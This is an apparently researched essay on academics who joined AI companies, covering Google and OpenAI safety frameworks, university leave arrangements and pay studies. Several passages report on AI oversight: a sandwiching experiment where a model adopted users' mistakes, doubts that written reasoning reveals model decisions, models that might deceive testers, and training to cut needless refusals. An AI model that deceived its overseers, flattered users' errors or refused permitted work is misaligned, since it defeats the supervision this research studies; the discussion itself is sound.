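The two companies' rules differ most on development. In the example above, OpenAI had to stop making the model more capable after the third test. Under Google's rules, Google could keep training a model that could help amateurs cause severe harm with a biological weapon, as long as it protected the weights well enough. Google requires safeguards against misuse only before it releases such a model to outsiders. For models that can speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal uses.

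Google is more specific about security. It uses a scale from the research organization RAND to recommend a level of protection for each critical threshold, with the highest for a model that could fully replace any of its teams of AI researchers. It admits that these measures will do little for society unless other companies adopt them too. Like OpenAI, it may take rivals into account, and can decide that a release adds little risk if a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public.

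Google gives outsiders less to check than OpenAI did in its 2023 rule. That rule had weaknesses, since OpenAI's staff did the scoring, but anyone could tell that a model rated High after safeguards should not be on sale. Google's term, "acceptable", is easier for a company to defend. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment in a newsletter on AI risk, considered the new version an improvement but called its governance section thin and criticized its reliance on internal judgment. That section is one paragraph long and names no committee or office, so it doesn't show whether Dragan could block a release.

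Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind in August 2026 and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over. This put Dragan's organization under a new chief, who could change its remit.

### Does a university post make a safety chief stronger or weaker?

A professor who can return to a university has less to fear from losing a company job, so they should find it easier to refuse an unsafe release. Neither Mądry nor Dragan is known to have refused one. When OpenAI took the Preparedness team away from Mądry, he moved to the new research job. He may have objected in private, or agreed with the decision.

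Safety leaders this senior have other places to go even without a university post, contrary to what the argument assumes. Leike had no professorship, and he resigned from OpenAI and criticized it publicly. John Schulman, who led alignment work after him, left for Anthropic that August. Their fallback was another AI company. A university post might still matter to someone who wanted to leave the industry or thought every company was moving too fast.

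OpenAI replaced its safety leaders often, whether or not they came from a university. Candela, a company executive, followed Mądry and lasted only about eight months. Mądry's short time in the post is therefore weak evidence that temporary outsiders are easy to push aside because they have fewer allies in the company and will probably leave soon anyway. Dragan, who at first gave part of her time to Berkeley, was still at Google DeepMind at least a year and a half after her appointment.

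Mądry's weak position had more to do with how OpenAI designed the job. The 2023 framework had management consult the board about the Safety Advisory Group's members, but it had no rule about who could appoint or remove the head of Preparedness. Altman could therefore replace the person whose reports might have delayed one of his releases. In September 2024, OpenAI made another professor, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee. Kolter is a board member, so he doesn't work for Altman.

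## Samuel Bowman and Ben Levinstein at Anthropic

Samuel Bowman, who studies language models at New York University (NYU), went to Anthropic in 2022 for a sabbatical year. He is still there more than four years later and is officially still an NYU professor. Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, also went to Anthropic on leave, and in March 2026 a philosophy blog reported that he was giving up his university post. A third professor, the physicist Jared Kaplan, cofounded Anthropic and is reportedly still on leave from Johns Hopkins.

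| | Bowman | Levinstein | Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates at Anthropic | Since June 2022 | By December 2025; start not public | Since its founding in 2021 |
| Arrangement | Sabbatical at first, now "long-term leave" | Leave; the kind is not public | Reportedly on leave; the kind is not public |
| Who paid | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Role | Leads a research group on alignment and AI welfare | Not public | Cofounder and chief science officer |
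| University post in December 2026 | Officially kept | Due to end in fall 2026; not confirmed | Reportedly kept |

### A sabbatical that kept getting longer

Bowman started at Anthropic in June 2022, according to The Org's *Sam Bowman*. AISafety.info's *What is Sam Bowman researching?* describes his leave from NYU as a sabbatical for the 2022–23 academic year. NYU had apparently just given him tenure. Later, NYU's *Sam Bowman* gave spring 2025 as the earliest end date, and Bowman listed the dates on his university page as "Summer 2022–?". On his current homepage, he calls it a "long-term leave" and gives no end date. NYU must have extended the leave at least twice, but the terms are not public.

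In a post announcing the NYU Alignment Research Group, Bowman explained why he had turned to safety. Models had matched people on most of the language tests that researchers took seriously in 2018 or 2019, and some of their new abilities had appeared by accident. He thought another decade or so of progress at that rate might produce systems that used language, reasoned and planned about as well as people. He expected such systems to be hard to supervise. A model trained to be truthful might learn to give whatever answers its developers believed, true or not, if it understood its situation well enough.

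Bowman wrote that stopping all such research worldwide would require extraordinary surveillance and sacrifice most of the benefits. He preferred to work on alignment, where many of the open problems resembled the language research he already did. He recommended Anthropic and other labs to job seekers, while conceding that some of them were plausibly doing some of the most dangerous work. These views explain why he went to Anthropic, but his reasons for staying are not public.

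The NYU group began with about a dozen researchers and some funding from Open Philanthropy. Bowman expected to add a couple of doctoral students in the next round of admissions. But NYU's *Advising and Admissions* shows he took no new students, visitors or staff for 2023–24 or 2024–25 and referred applicants to others in the group. He kept advising research at NYU for a while. He now says he led the group from 2022 to 2024, and in Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman* he writes of the time "when I was active at NYU".

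The group has continued since his involvement ended. In July 2026, Microsoft chose it for a network of outside researchers who help test the security of AI systems, and gave it $25,000. NYU's announcement (2026) still names Bowman as one of the group's three leaders, with He He and Mengye Ren, which doesn't match his own account. Without colleagues like the other two, his students would have had no obvious place to go.

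### Supervising a model that knows more than you do

In his first months at Anthropic, Bowman led an experiment on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are better at a task than the people supervising them. Training with human feedback works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers could not test solutions directly in 2022 because no model was better than people at most tasks.

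In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, had proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, who check the results only at the end. If a method of supervision works in this setting, it might also work when the model knows more than every expert.

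Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and the researchers used an answer key in place of the experts. Kaplan and one other person oversaw the project.

One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection drawn mostly from practice exams for students and professionals. The other used QuALITY, a reading test that Bowman's NYU group had helped create. Its questions are about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants got five minutes, so they had to rely on the assistant, which had the whole story in its context.

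Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited ten people, five for each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone, without searching the web. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. Participants could restart the conversation whenever they suspected that the model was defending an earlier mistake.

| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
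|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, by vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, by vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did about 10 percentage points better than the best result for the model alone, and 18 to 28 points better than they did by themselves. The model had more factual knowledge, but the people were better at noticing when its answers didn't fit together. They learned to trust it on history and definitions and to distrust its arithmetic and long arguments. Some asked about each of the four choices as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation, to check whether the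 model's answers were consistent. On the reading test, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the story. The model readily changed its answers when corrected, which helped when the person was right, but it often adopted the person's mistakes too.

### How far the result goes

These figures come from eight people. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task who had outscored the model without help, with 84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY. There was a reason to exclude them, since sandwiching requires people who lack something the model has. Including them would have raised the averages for people alone to about 63 percent on MMLU and 57 percent on QuALITY. It might also have shown whether a model like this helps people who already know more than it does.

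The participants' confidence is more worrying than their errors. Each one rated how sure they were, and Bowman and colleagues determined the group's answer by multiplying the probabilities participants gave each choice, so one person who is certain of answer B outvotes three who are 60 percent sure of A. With the model's help, the MMLU group reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, and about one in five of those answers was wrong. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims because they didn't know enough to doubt them. A supervisor in the real world would have no answer key to catch these errors.

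The participants saw the correct answer after every question, which could have taught them which methods worked, though their accuracy barely improved between the first and second halves of the task. The model also wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Bowman and colleagues said the method wasn't good enough for high-stakes use, but they had shown that researchers could study the problem with existing models.

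One of the more ambitious methods they hoped to see tested was debate, in which models argue for different answers and a person judges. Bowman's NYU group tried it on reading questions with a time limit, and Bowman reported in a forum comment that adding a round of counterarguments didn't help. He was still optimistic about debate in general, but not on that task or with so little time for discussion. A later paper he posted on the same forum, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, has a more encouraging result in its title.

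Other work has cast doubt on one of the participants' favorite techniques, asking the model to explain its reasoning step by step. In the experiments Bowman discussed on the forum, cutting off or deleting that reasoning changed the final answer less as models got larger, and large models often gave the same answer anyway. He thought this painted "a pretty discouraging picture" of written reasoning as a tool for oversight, at least with the models and training methods of the time. Looking up a quotation in the story is a more reliable check because it doesn't depend on how the model arrived at its answer.

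MMLU is no longer suitable for an experiment like this because the best models no longer score between ordinary people and experts. They now score about 90 percent, which is the estimated score for experts.

### A philosopher of belief

Bowman and colleagues suspected that their model contained knowledge that was missing from its answers, and suggested that researchers might find it by examining the model's internal states. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, which Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann published in 2024, discusses the practical and conceptual obstacles to reading a model's beliefs from those states. A lie is a statement that the speaker doesn't believe, so a lie detector for models needs an account of what it means for a model to believe something. Levinstein and Herrmann's next paper, listed by the University of Illinois, proposed standards for deciding when a model's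 internal state counts as a belief.

Most of Levinstein's earlier work was about rational belief and action in general. He spent 2015–16 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity's survival, and joined the University of Illinois in 2017, according to his *Curriculum Vitæ*. His Illinois profile says he favors "accuracy first" theories, which start from the goal of accuracy to explain what makes a belief rational. It also says "on some days" he favors functional decision theory, in which an agent asks what would happen if every agent running the same algorithm made the same choice. By 2022 he had a Mellon grant to study how AI makes decisions, as Winans (2022) reported in *Studying the decisions of artificial intelligence*.

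Levinstein's role at Anthropic is not public. Blockchain.News' *AI Industry Attracts Top Philosophy Talent* (2025) relays a December 2025 post in which the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah named him alongside two other philosophers at the company, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) also lists him but doesn't describe his job. He could plausibly be working on what models believe or how they make decisions, but that is a guess.

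Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* reported that Levinstein had been on leave at Anthropic and would leave Illinois in the fall to continue there. An undated Illinois page still lists him as an associate professor, so it isn't clear whether he has formally left.

### How philosophers reacted

Leiter Reports, a widely read philosophy blog, asked whether this was the first time a tenured philosopher had left academia for an AI company. Two readers offered earlier examples, and neither objected to the move. One suggested Joshua Cohen, who went from Stanford to Apple's internal university, if Apple counted as an AI company in 2014. The other named Lisa Miracchi Titus, who had given up a tenured post to work at Meta.

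Most readers on Daily Nous just added names to the list. One reader, Richard Wood, hoped that companies were hiring philosophers to study basic questions about machine intelligence, but worried that they might only be trying to "ease the acceptance" of their products. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that some critics call this "ethics-washing". H. Mustafa Akyol has a subtler worry. In an essay that The Philosopher (2026) introduced in *Your Sunday Read*, he argues that institutional pressure can lead philosophers to carry out a company's framework when they should be questioning it.

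None of these critics wrote about Levinstein in particular, and outsiders can't judge whether the charge applies to him without knowing what he does. His record is some evidence against it, since he published a paper arguing that nobody had a working lie detector, something that would be very convenient for an AI company. If he keeps publishing results like that at Anthropic, Akyol's worry will look less serious.

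Anthropic has been recruiting other philosophers. Its cofounder Jack Clark said, "We've just hired a whole bunch of them here" (University of York, *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI*, 2026). But a doctoral student in AI ethics complained on Daily Nous that most of the openings required programming experience.

### Kaplan, and leave without a fixed period

Kaplan became a physics professor at Johns Hopkins in 2012, according to the Simons Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, Ph.D*. He then helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI before cofounding Anthropic. Unlike the others, he left to run a company, and safety research is only part of what he oversees there.

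Boston Consulting Group's *Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that Jared Kaplan "remains on leave" from Johns Hopkins but gives no source. The Hertz Foundation's undated *Jared Kaplan, PhD* also calls him an associate professor there. Confirmation from the university is missing, as are the dates and terms of any leave. If he has been away since Anthropic's founding, the leave has lasted about five years.

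Kothari and colleagues recommend flexible leave because they think universities gain more by letting professors move between academic and commercial jobs than by forcing them to choose. That is plausible for someone like Duvenaud, who came back after sixteen months with new questions. What NYU gains from Bowman's fifth year away is less clear, apart from his name and a chance that he returns. Stanford or Harvard would normally have made him choose after two years.

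A fixed period of leave also protects the professor. The right to return is supposed to make it easier to disagree with a company, but it loses value as students graduate and colleagues take over the research group. After four years, Bowman would still have his title but would have to rebuild much of his group.

An open-ended leave makes planning difficult for the department, which can't be sure whether the absent professor's post is vacant. A resignation removes that uncertainty, so if Levinstein has left as planned, Illinois has lost a philosopher who understands language models but can try to hire another.

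## Professors who joined AI companies in 2026, and two scholars who refused

Levinstein's move was one of many in 2026. 爱范儿 reported that by July, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, was joking that academia had a new catchphrase about joining Anthropic. The companies were hiring well beyond computer science, and most of the professors they hired do not seem to be working on safety.

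### How many moved, and how many for safety

The Atlantic published the largest count on July 21, finding more than 80 current or former professors at leading AI companies. In *他们为什么都去了 AI Lab？*, a report on why prominent researchers join these companies, Wu (2026) writes that the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and that the magazine considered its total too low. Because the total includes former professors, it probably covers people who left their universities years ago. It also doesn't show how many work on safety.

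The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites a study of 211 AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of those, 62 left to found start-ups. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures rose sharply in 2026. The Information reported his remarks in July, and Zhang Yaqi summarized that report for a Chinese financial news site in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*.

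News reports from that summer name at least ten professors who joined AI companies, or announced that they would, between March and July:

| Work at the company | Professors |
|---|---|
| AI safety | Jacob Tsimerman (OpenAI) |
| Pretraining | Jelani Nelson (Anthropic) |
| Economic effects of AI | Alexander Imas (Google), Chad Jones and Anton Korinek (Anthropic) |
| Not established | Maissam Barkeshli (Anthropic), Rahul Jain (Google DeepMind), Sanmi Koyejo and Bo Li (Meta), Weijie Su (OpenAI) |

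Only Tsimerman announced a job in safety. The real number may be higher, because it is unclear what five others work on. Li, for instance, founded Virtue AI with Dawn Song of Berkeley and other academics to test and protect AI systems, and its team later went to Meta. A reasonable guess is that one to three of the ten moves concern safety. The list favors professors well known enough for reporters to notice, so the share among all who moved could be quite different.

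The three economists are harder to classify. They study AI's effect on the economy, and mass unemployment would be a serious harm, but they do not work on making the models safer. If their work counted as safety, the share would be four to six in ten.

At least seven of the ten went on leave. Tsimerman, Nelson, Jain, Su and the three economists all kept a university post to go back to, at least at first.

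### Jacob Tsimerman's two announcements

Tsimerman, a 38-year-old number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026. He had helped prove the André–Oort conjecture, a statement about geometry that matters for much of modern number theory. When asked about his plans at the press conference afterwards, he said he would soon start a job in OpenAI's safety division.

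He had been preparing for the change for some time. In 2025 he coauthored a paper that categorized the ways AI might kill all or nearly all of humanity. *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) reports that he was also turning away graduate students who ignored AI, because he no longer knew what lay ahead for mathematics. At OpenAI he hoped to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to evaluate AI's progress and understand its decisions.

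BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) described Tsimerman as leaving the university, but Cohen wrote that he was taking leave, as did Tiku in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026). Leave is also more likely given what happened next.

Seven weeks after the press conference, Tsimerman announced that he had cofounded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director. The institute is independent of any company or university, will be based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and begins its first full research semester in January 2027. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* still calls him a Toronto professor and describes no role for OpenAI in his plans. It is unclear whether he started the OpenAI job or means to do both.

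| | Tsimerman | Nelson |
|---|---|---|
| Dates at the company | Announced in July 2026; start not confirmed | From July 2026 |
| Arrangement | Leave; the kind and length are not public | "Industrial leave"; the length is not public |
| Who paid | Not public | Not public |
| Role | Researcher in OpenAI's safety division, as announced | Member of Anthropic's pretraining team |
| Results | Not established | Not established |
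| University post | Still a Toronto professor in September 2026 | Kept; gave up the department chair |

In July, Tsimerman had told the Toronto Star that the best place for him to work on safety was inside a machine learning lab. Judging by the institute, he now seems to see at least some of the work differently. He told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are comfortable in that situation. Among other things, he wants to find out how to look at the "pile of numbers" inside a neural network and work out what it has learned. Researchers can start on that question with models whose weights are already public.

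The institute will work much like a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. It will skip peer review where that would slow it down and publish through lecture notes and blogs. Tsimerman said the founders would be "thrilled to be scooped", which a company racing its competitors would be unlikely to say.

When Tsimerman first announced the OpenAI job, the machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared it to hiring the footballer Lionel Messi as a project manager. That complaint is fair if safety research at a company mostly means running large experiments, but weaker if the field lacks basic theory, as both Tsimerman and Aaronson believe. Aaronson left OpenAI after two years without such a theory, however, which is not very encouraging.

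### Jelani Nelson and the limits of the word "safety"

Nelson, a theoretical computer scientist, chaired Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences until July 2026. Berkeley announced that he was stepping down to begin an industrial leave, and Anthropic confirmed that he had joined its pretraining team, according to Wu. Wu points out that Nelson hadn't resigned his professorship, although some accounts of the summer's moves treated everyone on the list as having quit.

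If the University of California's usual rules on unpaid leave apply to him, Berkeley will have to decide by the summer of 2027 whether to renew his leave.

Nelson is presumably helping to make Claude more capable, since pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and ability. His reasons are not public, and it seems better to count him as working on capabilities. Anthropic describes its position as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it's better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. Nelson's work could count as safety work on that view because it helps keep Anthropic there. But the same argument would cover almost every job at the company, including the ones that speed up the race the safety researchers worry about.

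His colleague Dragan went to Google DeepMind to run safety teams. Both joined frontier labs with a right to return to their university, so a count of professors on leave would put them in the same category.

### The arguments for going

People who went to work on safety usually mention access first. Tsimerman did so in July, and Dragan had asked for data, compute and budget. Their argument is strong for research that depends on unreleased or partly trained models.

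The argument is harder to apply to the economists. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, had pushed the company to share data on how people use ChatGPT. When policymakers at a summit in India asked her about it in February, she had to explain that a worker's chats would give them only partial information, because they don't show whether an AI agent is about to replace that worker. She told Tiku that watching a company redesign its whole workflow would show this. An economist could do that from a university by studying the firms that buy AI.

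Jones, Korinek and Imas may still get Anthropic and Google to release more data. Molly Kinder, who runs an organization concerned with AI's effects on workers, expects them to push for it. Anthropic already publishes some data, and its cofounder Jack Clark has said that the company's research produces "better data for the world" even when the findings are bad news about AI. If the three succeed, other economists will benefit too, which is a better reason to join the companies than anything they could learn alone.

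Another argument is that time is short. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, who is on leave from Duke, defends publishing quickly so that policymakers can act "while the window for making decisions is still open". Wu similarly argues that if companies settle the design of their models and their safety habits in the next three years, a professor who arrives in ten will have little left to influence.

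Wu also warns against treating the moves as evidence that the window is closing. People who think a turning point is near are more likely to join a lab, so the professors who went don't represent expert opinion overall. Their own experience with the models can also persuade them. Alex Lupsasca, a Vanderbilt physicist who studies black holes, doubted the models until GPT-5 Pro reproduced one of his mathematical results in a test he had designed. He has worked for both Vanderbilt and OpenAI since October 2025. The test is good evidence that the models can help physicists, but it doesn't show how soon a lab will make its important decisions about safety.

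Few of them mention money, though it must matter to some. Tiku notes that the companies offer better pay and possibly stock options. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. That researcher had cofounded a start-up, so the offer is a poor guide to what a number theorist or an economist would get.

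### Can an insider change the company?

The hope of influencing a company's decisions is probably the most important argument for going, and the evidence on it is mixed. In October 2026, New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, summarizes the interviews. The eight had known about the dangers before they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they came to trust the companies' leaders less. Employees said that leaders would listen carefully and promise changes, then do nothing.

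One of the eight, Jacob Coxon, had worked on making models more capable and autonomous. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May and quit four months later because he was frightened by what he expected the next models to be able to do. Some of the rest had objected to military work, and others thought, as Mishkin does, that they could do better research on unemployment outside a company.

People who quit are more likely than most to feel that they failed to change anything, so the interviews can't show how often insiders succeed. That same month, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their companies and reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, employees of frontier labs had asked in an open letter for American infrastructure that could pause or slow AI development. Tsimerman welcomed the letter.

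The cases in earlier sections are more relevant to professors on leave than Curi's report or the interviews, neither of which is about them. OpenAI adopted the training method Barak worked on, which promised fewer needless refusals as well as safer answers, but it shelved Aaronson's watermark for fear of losing customers. Mądry, whose rules could have delayed a release, lost his post within a year. The companies seem more willing to take a professor's advice when it also improves the product. A professor who joins to slow a company down can expect more resistance, and will have less time to build support among colleagues if the leave ends after a year or two.

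Wu suggests three questions for judging whether "I have to be inside to change things" is a real plan or an excuse: can the researcher still disagree in public, does the company let outsiders test its models, and does anyone outside the company have the power to check it? These are better questions than whether the person sounds sincere, and a professor could ask them before signing a contract.

### Why Chandar and Frazier said no

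In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (September 2026), Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas write that friends and colleagues have left both their universities for what they call the "Silicon Tower", where knowledge of AI is increasingly concentrated. They fear that if professors and students keep leaving, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what AI labs build.

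Chandar and Frazier begin by pointing out that the labs' employees use models months ahead of anything the public has, and that, by OpenAI's figures, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day its median researcher puts in. They take this as a reason to keep experts outside the labs. Someone considering a job at a lab could see the same facts as a reason to go, because an expert who has never used the current models may give regulators outdated advice.

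Who is right depends largely on the subject. A law professor advising a legislature on liability can learn most of what they need to know about the models' abilities from released models and published tests, but a researcher can't use those to find out why a particular unreleased model deceives its testers. Chandar and Frazier's argument is strongest for people who study regulation and the economy, areas where the labs did some of their most visible hiring in 2026.

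Kinder told Tiku that there "isn't an endless bench" of people who both understand the technology and have the public's trust, and that it would be a loss if the new recruits couldn't speak freely. In July, Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI while on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, which said he was serving as an independent expert. He may well give the same advice he would have given from Stanford, but others on the task force can't check whether he does.

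Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, went further and announced in May that he would never work for a Big Tech company. He said the idea came from a friend on Capitol Hill, who told him that lawmakers prefer to hear from experts with some connection to industry. If the friend is right, Casper's promise will reduce his influence with lawmakers, the people he most wants to reach.

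Casper worries most that a company can affect research without hiring anyone. He said that most people on the floor of his former office at MIT had at least a vague idea of a future at Anthropic. A student who hopes for a job there might avoid a project that would embarrass the company, and nobody would know the project had been possible. This is plausible but hard to test, and one floor at MIT isn't much evidence. Casper doesn't claim to be free of the problem himself. With federal science funding uncertain, he would accept an AI company's money if it came through a third party.

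Brad Carson, a former president of the University of Tulsa, worries more about direct control than about hints. He told Tiku that a scientist who goes to work for Exxon can't write whatever they like about climate change, and that the same is true at AI companies. Carson chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, so it would be hard to call him hostile to the industry.

### Will they come back?

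Gonzalez wouldn't object to the leaves if they worked as intended, with professors learning things in industry that they couldn't have learned at a university and bringing them back to their students. But he expects most of his colleagues who took leave for AI labs to stay there. He said that if he had industry's resources, he would find it very hard to give them up and go back to doing research with graduate students who had little equipment.

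The general pattern supports him. About 70 percent of the American AI researchers who moved to companies were still there five years later, according to 爱范儿, but that group includes people who resigned with no plan to return. Among the professors described earlier, Aaronson and Duvenaud returned to their universities, Barak returned part-time, Bowman has not returned, and Levinstein was due to resign.

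Gonzalez thinks people stay at AI companies for the equipment, and the two who returned fully did so to work on problems that mostly need little of it. If he is right, Tsimerman and Nelson, who are known for work in mathematics and the theory of algorithms, could return more easily than someone who trains large models. But after a year on a pretraining team, Nelson may no longer want to work on the problems he left.

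Wu is more hopeful than Gonzalez and expects that professors will continue to go to labs on leave and that some industry researchers will come back to teach. The 2026 moves fit either forecast so far, because most of the leaves haven't had time to end. Jones will reach Stanford's normal two-year limit on leave in 2028.

### What universities lose, and what they have done

Jennifer Chayes, the dean of Berkeley's college of computing, worries that professors are leaving for companies that build closed models. She thinks this weakens the West's position in open models, whose weights anyone can download, just when it needs them to compete with China's. She told The Atlantic that university departments might survive, but she was less sure about the open system of innovation around them.

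Some of the people on the 2026 list worked on open models. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, before Koyejo left for Meta. Jain studied reinforcement learning for small open models before he went to Google DeepMind. But companies already build nearly all notable models, including many of the open ones, so keeping every professor at Berkeley and Stanford would not by itself produce a Western rival to the best Chinese models.

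Chayes's concern seems better founded for research and software that everyone uses. Berkeley labs produced Spark and Ray, widely used programs for spreading large computations over many machines. The Linux Foundation credits the labs' five-year horizons for both, and says the work of academics who leave for industry now stays with their employers. Zhang adds that university computer scientists have long published methods that help others train and run models more efficiently and safely. A company can keep such a method secret as long as the method gives it an advantage.

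The public response from universities has been modest. Berkeley appointed Ana Arias to replace Nelson as chair and announced his leave in the same notice. The appointment kept the department running but did not address the difference in resources that Gonzalez describes.

The Leiden Declaration of 2026, which mathematicians proposed and the International Mathematical Union supports, asks researchers to disclose their use of AI and to remain responsible for the correctness of their results. It also warns that companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their models can do. It calls for public computing facilities that don't depend on industry, which would give people like Gonzalez's colleagues one less reason to stay away from their universities. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist who has stayed at UCLA and uses AI models in his own work, supports the declaration.

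## What studies measured: return, publication, pay and students

Two large studies have followed AI researchers who left North American universities for companies. Neither separates safety researchers from other AI researchers or looks at people on leave. Their data end in 2018 and 2021, before Aaronson or Bowman went on leave. But the studies measure things that a handful of cases can't show, such as how much less people publish after they move and what happens to the students they would have taught.

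### What counts as a permanent move

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, matched the names on published papers to US Census Bureau payroll records from 2001 to 2021. This gave them the job histories of about 42,000 AI researchers, including people who had stopped publishing. They counted someone as an AI researcher if the field they published in most was machine learning, computer vision or one of five related subjects. One paper was enough to be included, so the 42,000 include doctoral students as well as professors. They counted every employer outside higher education as "industry", including hospitals.

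To measure how leaving higher education affects a researcher's output, the study followed permanent movers, defined as people who worked in higher education for four years before changing employers and outside it for the next four, counting the year of the move. The comparison group also changed employers but stayed in higher education for all eight years. This is a better comparison than people who never moved, because people who change jobs may differ from those who don't, and they often get a raise wherever they go. The study compared people of the same age and field in the same years. It left out the year just before the move, because someone looking for a new job may already be working less at the old one.

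The results are therefore relative to people who changed universities. Suppose people who left for industry went from 2 papers a year to 1, while people who changed universities went from 3 to 4. The first group's output fell to 0.5 times its old level and the second group's rose to 1.33 times. Dividing 0.5 by 1.33 gives 0.375, so the estimated effect of leaving would be a 62.5 percent reduction in publication.

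A professor who takes two years of leave and then returns belongs to neither group, because the stay at the company is too short to count as permanent but still excludes the professor from the comparison group. Someone who stays away for four years counts as a permanent mover, even if the university still lists them as faculty. If the data ran to the present, Bowman would probably count as a permanent mover, although he is officially still an NYU professor. The data might not show a move for Aaronson at all, because the payroll records don't cover most contractors.

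### Fewer papers, more patents

| | Papers per year | Chance of publishing anything that year | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the move | −25% | −13 points | +34% |
| One year later | −49% | −29 points | +45% |
| Two years later | −59% | −29 points | +57% |
| Three years later | −65% | −30 points | +63% |

Before the move, the people who left published about 2.1 papers a year, and 65 percent of them published something in a given year. The fall in papers after three years is probably between 57 and 71 percent.

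The fall is gradual, presumably because papers written at the university keep coming out for a while. If the same is true of people on leave, a professor may publish about as much as usual during a year at a company and publish less only after returning.

Patents rose by about 530 percent, from an average of only one patent per year for every 17 researchers. The estimate is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with anything from twice as many patents to 18 times as many. Akcigit and colleagues interpret the two results together as a shift from open science to research that companies keep for themselves.

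That is probably part of the explanation, but some of the people who left may have stopped doing research. Those over 45, for example, were more likely than younger ones to go into health care. So the 65 percent figure doesn't measure how much a frontier lab keeps its staff from publishing, and it would be a poor forecast for researchers like Grosse and Barak, who both published substantial papers with company colleagues.

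### Pay

Three years after the move, people who had left for industry earned 63 percent more than they would have by changing universities. For scientists in all fields, the difference was 23 percent.

It would be a mistake to apply the 63 percent to a tenured professor. The averages in the study imply that the people who left had been earning roughly $57,000 a year, against $90,000 for those who moved between universities. (These figures, like the rest of the study's, are in 2015 dollars.) A salary of $57,000 suggests a postdoc, or a doctoral student close to finishing. The pay of the best-paid researchers is a better guide to what a senior professor might be offered:

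| AI researchers' annual earnings | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| University, 90th percentile | $183,500 | $185,700 |
| Industry, 90th percentile | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| University, 99th percentile | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, 99th percentile | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |

At the 99th percentile, the gap between company and university pay grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. Even at the 90th, moving from the company salary to the university one would mean a 64 percent pay cut, though the same person might not rank equally high in both places. The figures exclude unexercised stock options, which can be a large part of pay at a young company.

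Those options may matter more now than they did in 2021. *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, told Business Insider she worries about losing professors to frontier labs. She named compute, data and the labs' possible stock market listings as attractions. Two of her professors, Chad Jones and Andrew Hall, are away this year.

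Researchers will give up some money for the freedom to publish. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier's essay *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (Schneier on Security) cites evidence that industry research jobs that allow publication pay about 20 percent less than comparable jobs that forbid it. They think universities should compete on intellectual freedom and spend any spare money on students and postdocs instead of star professors. But a 20 percent pay cut is much smaller than a 64 percent one, so freedom alone probably won't bring many people back. Raising pay for junior researchers makes more sense, given who is leaving.

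### Most of those who leave are young

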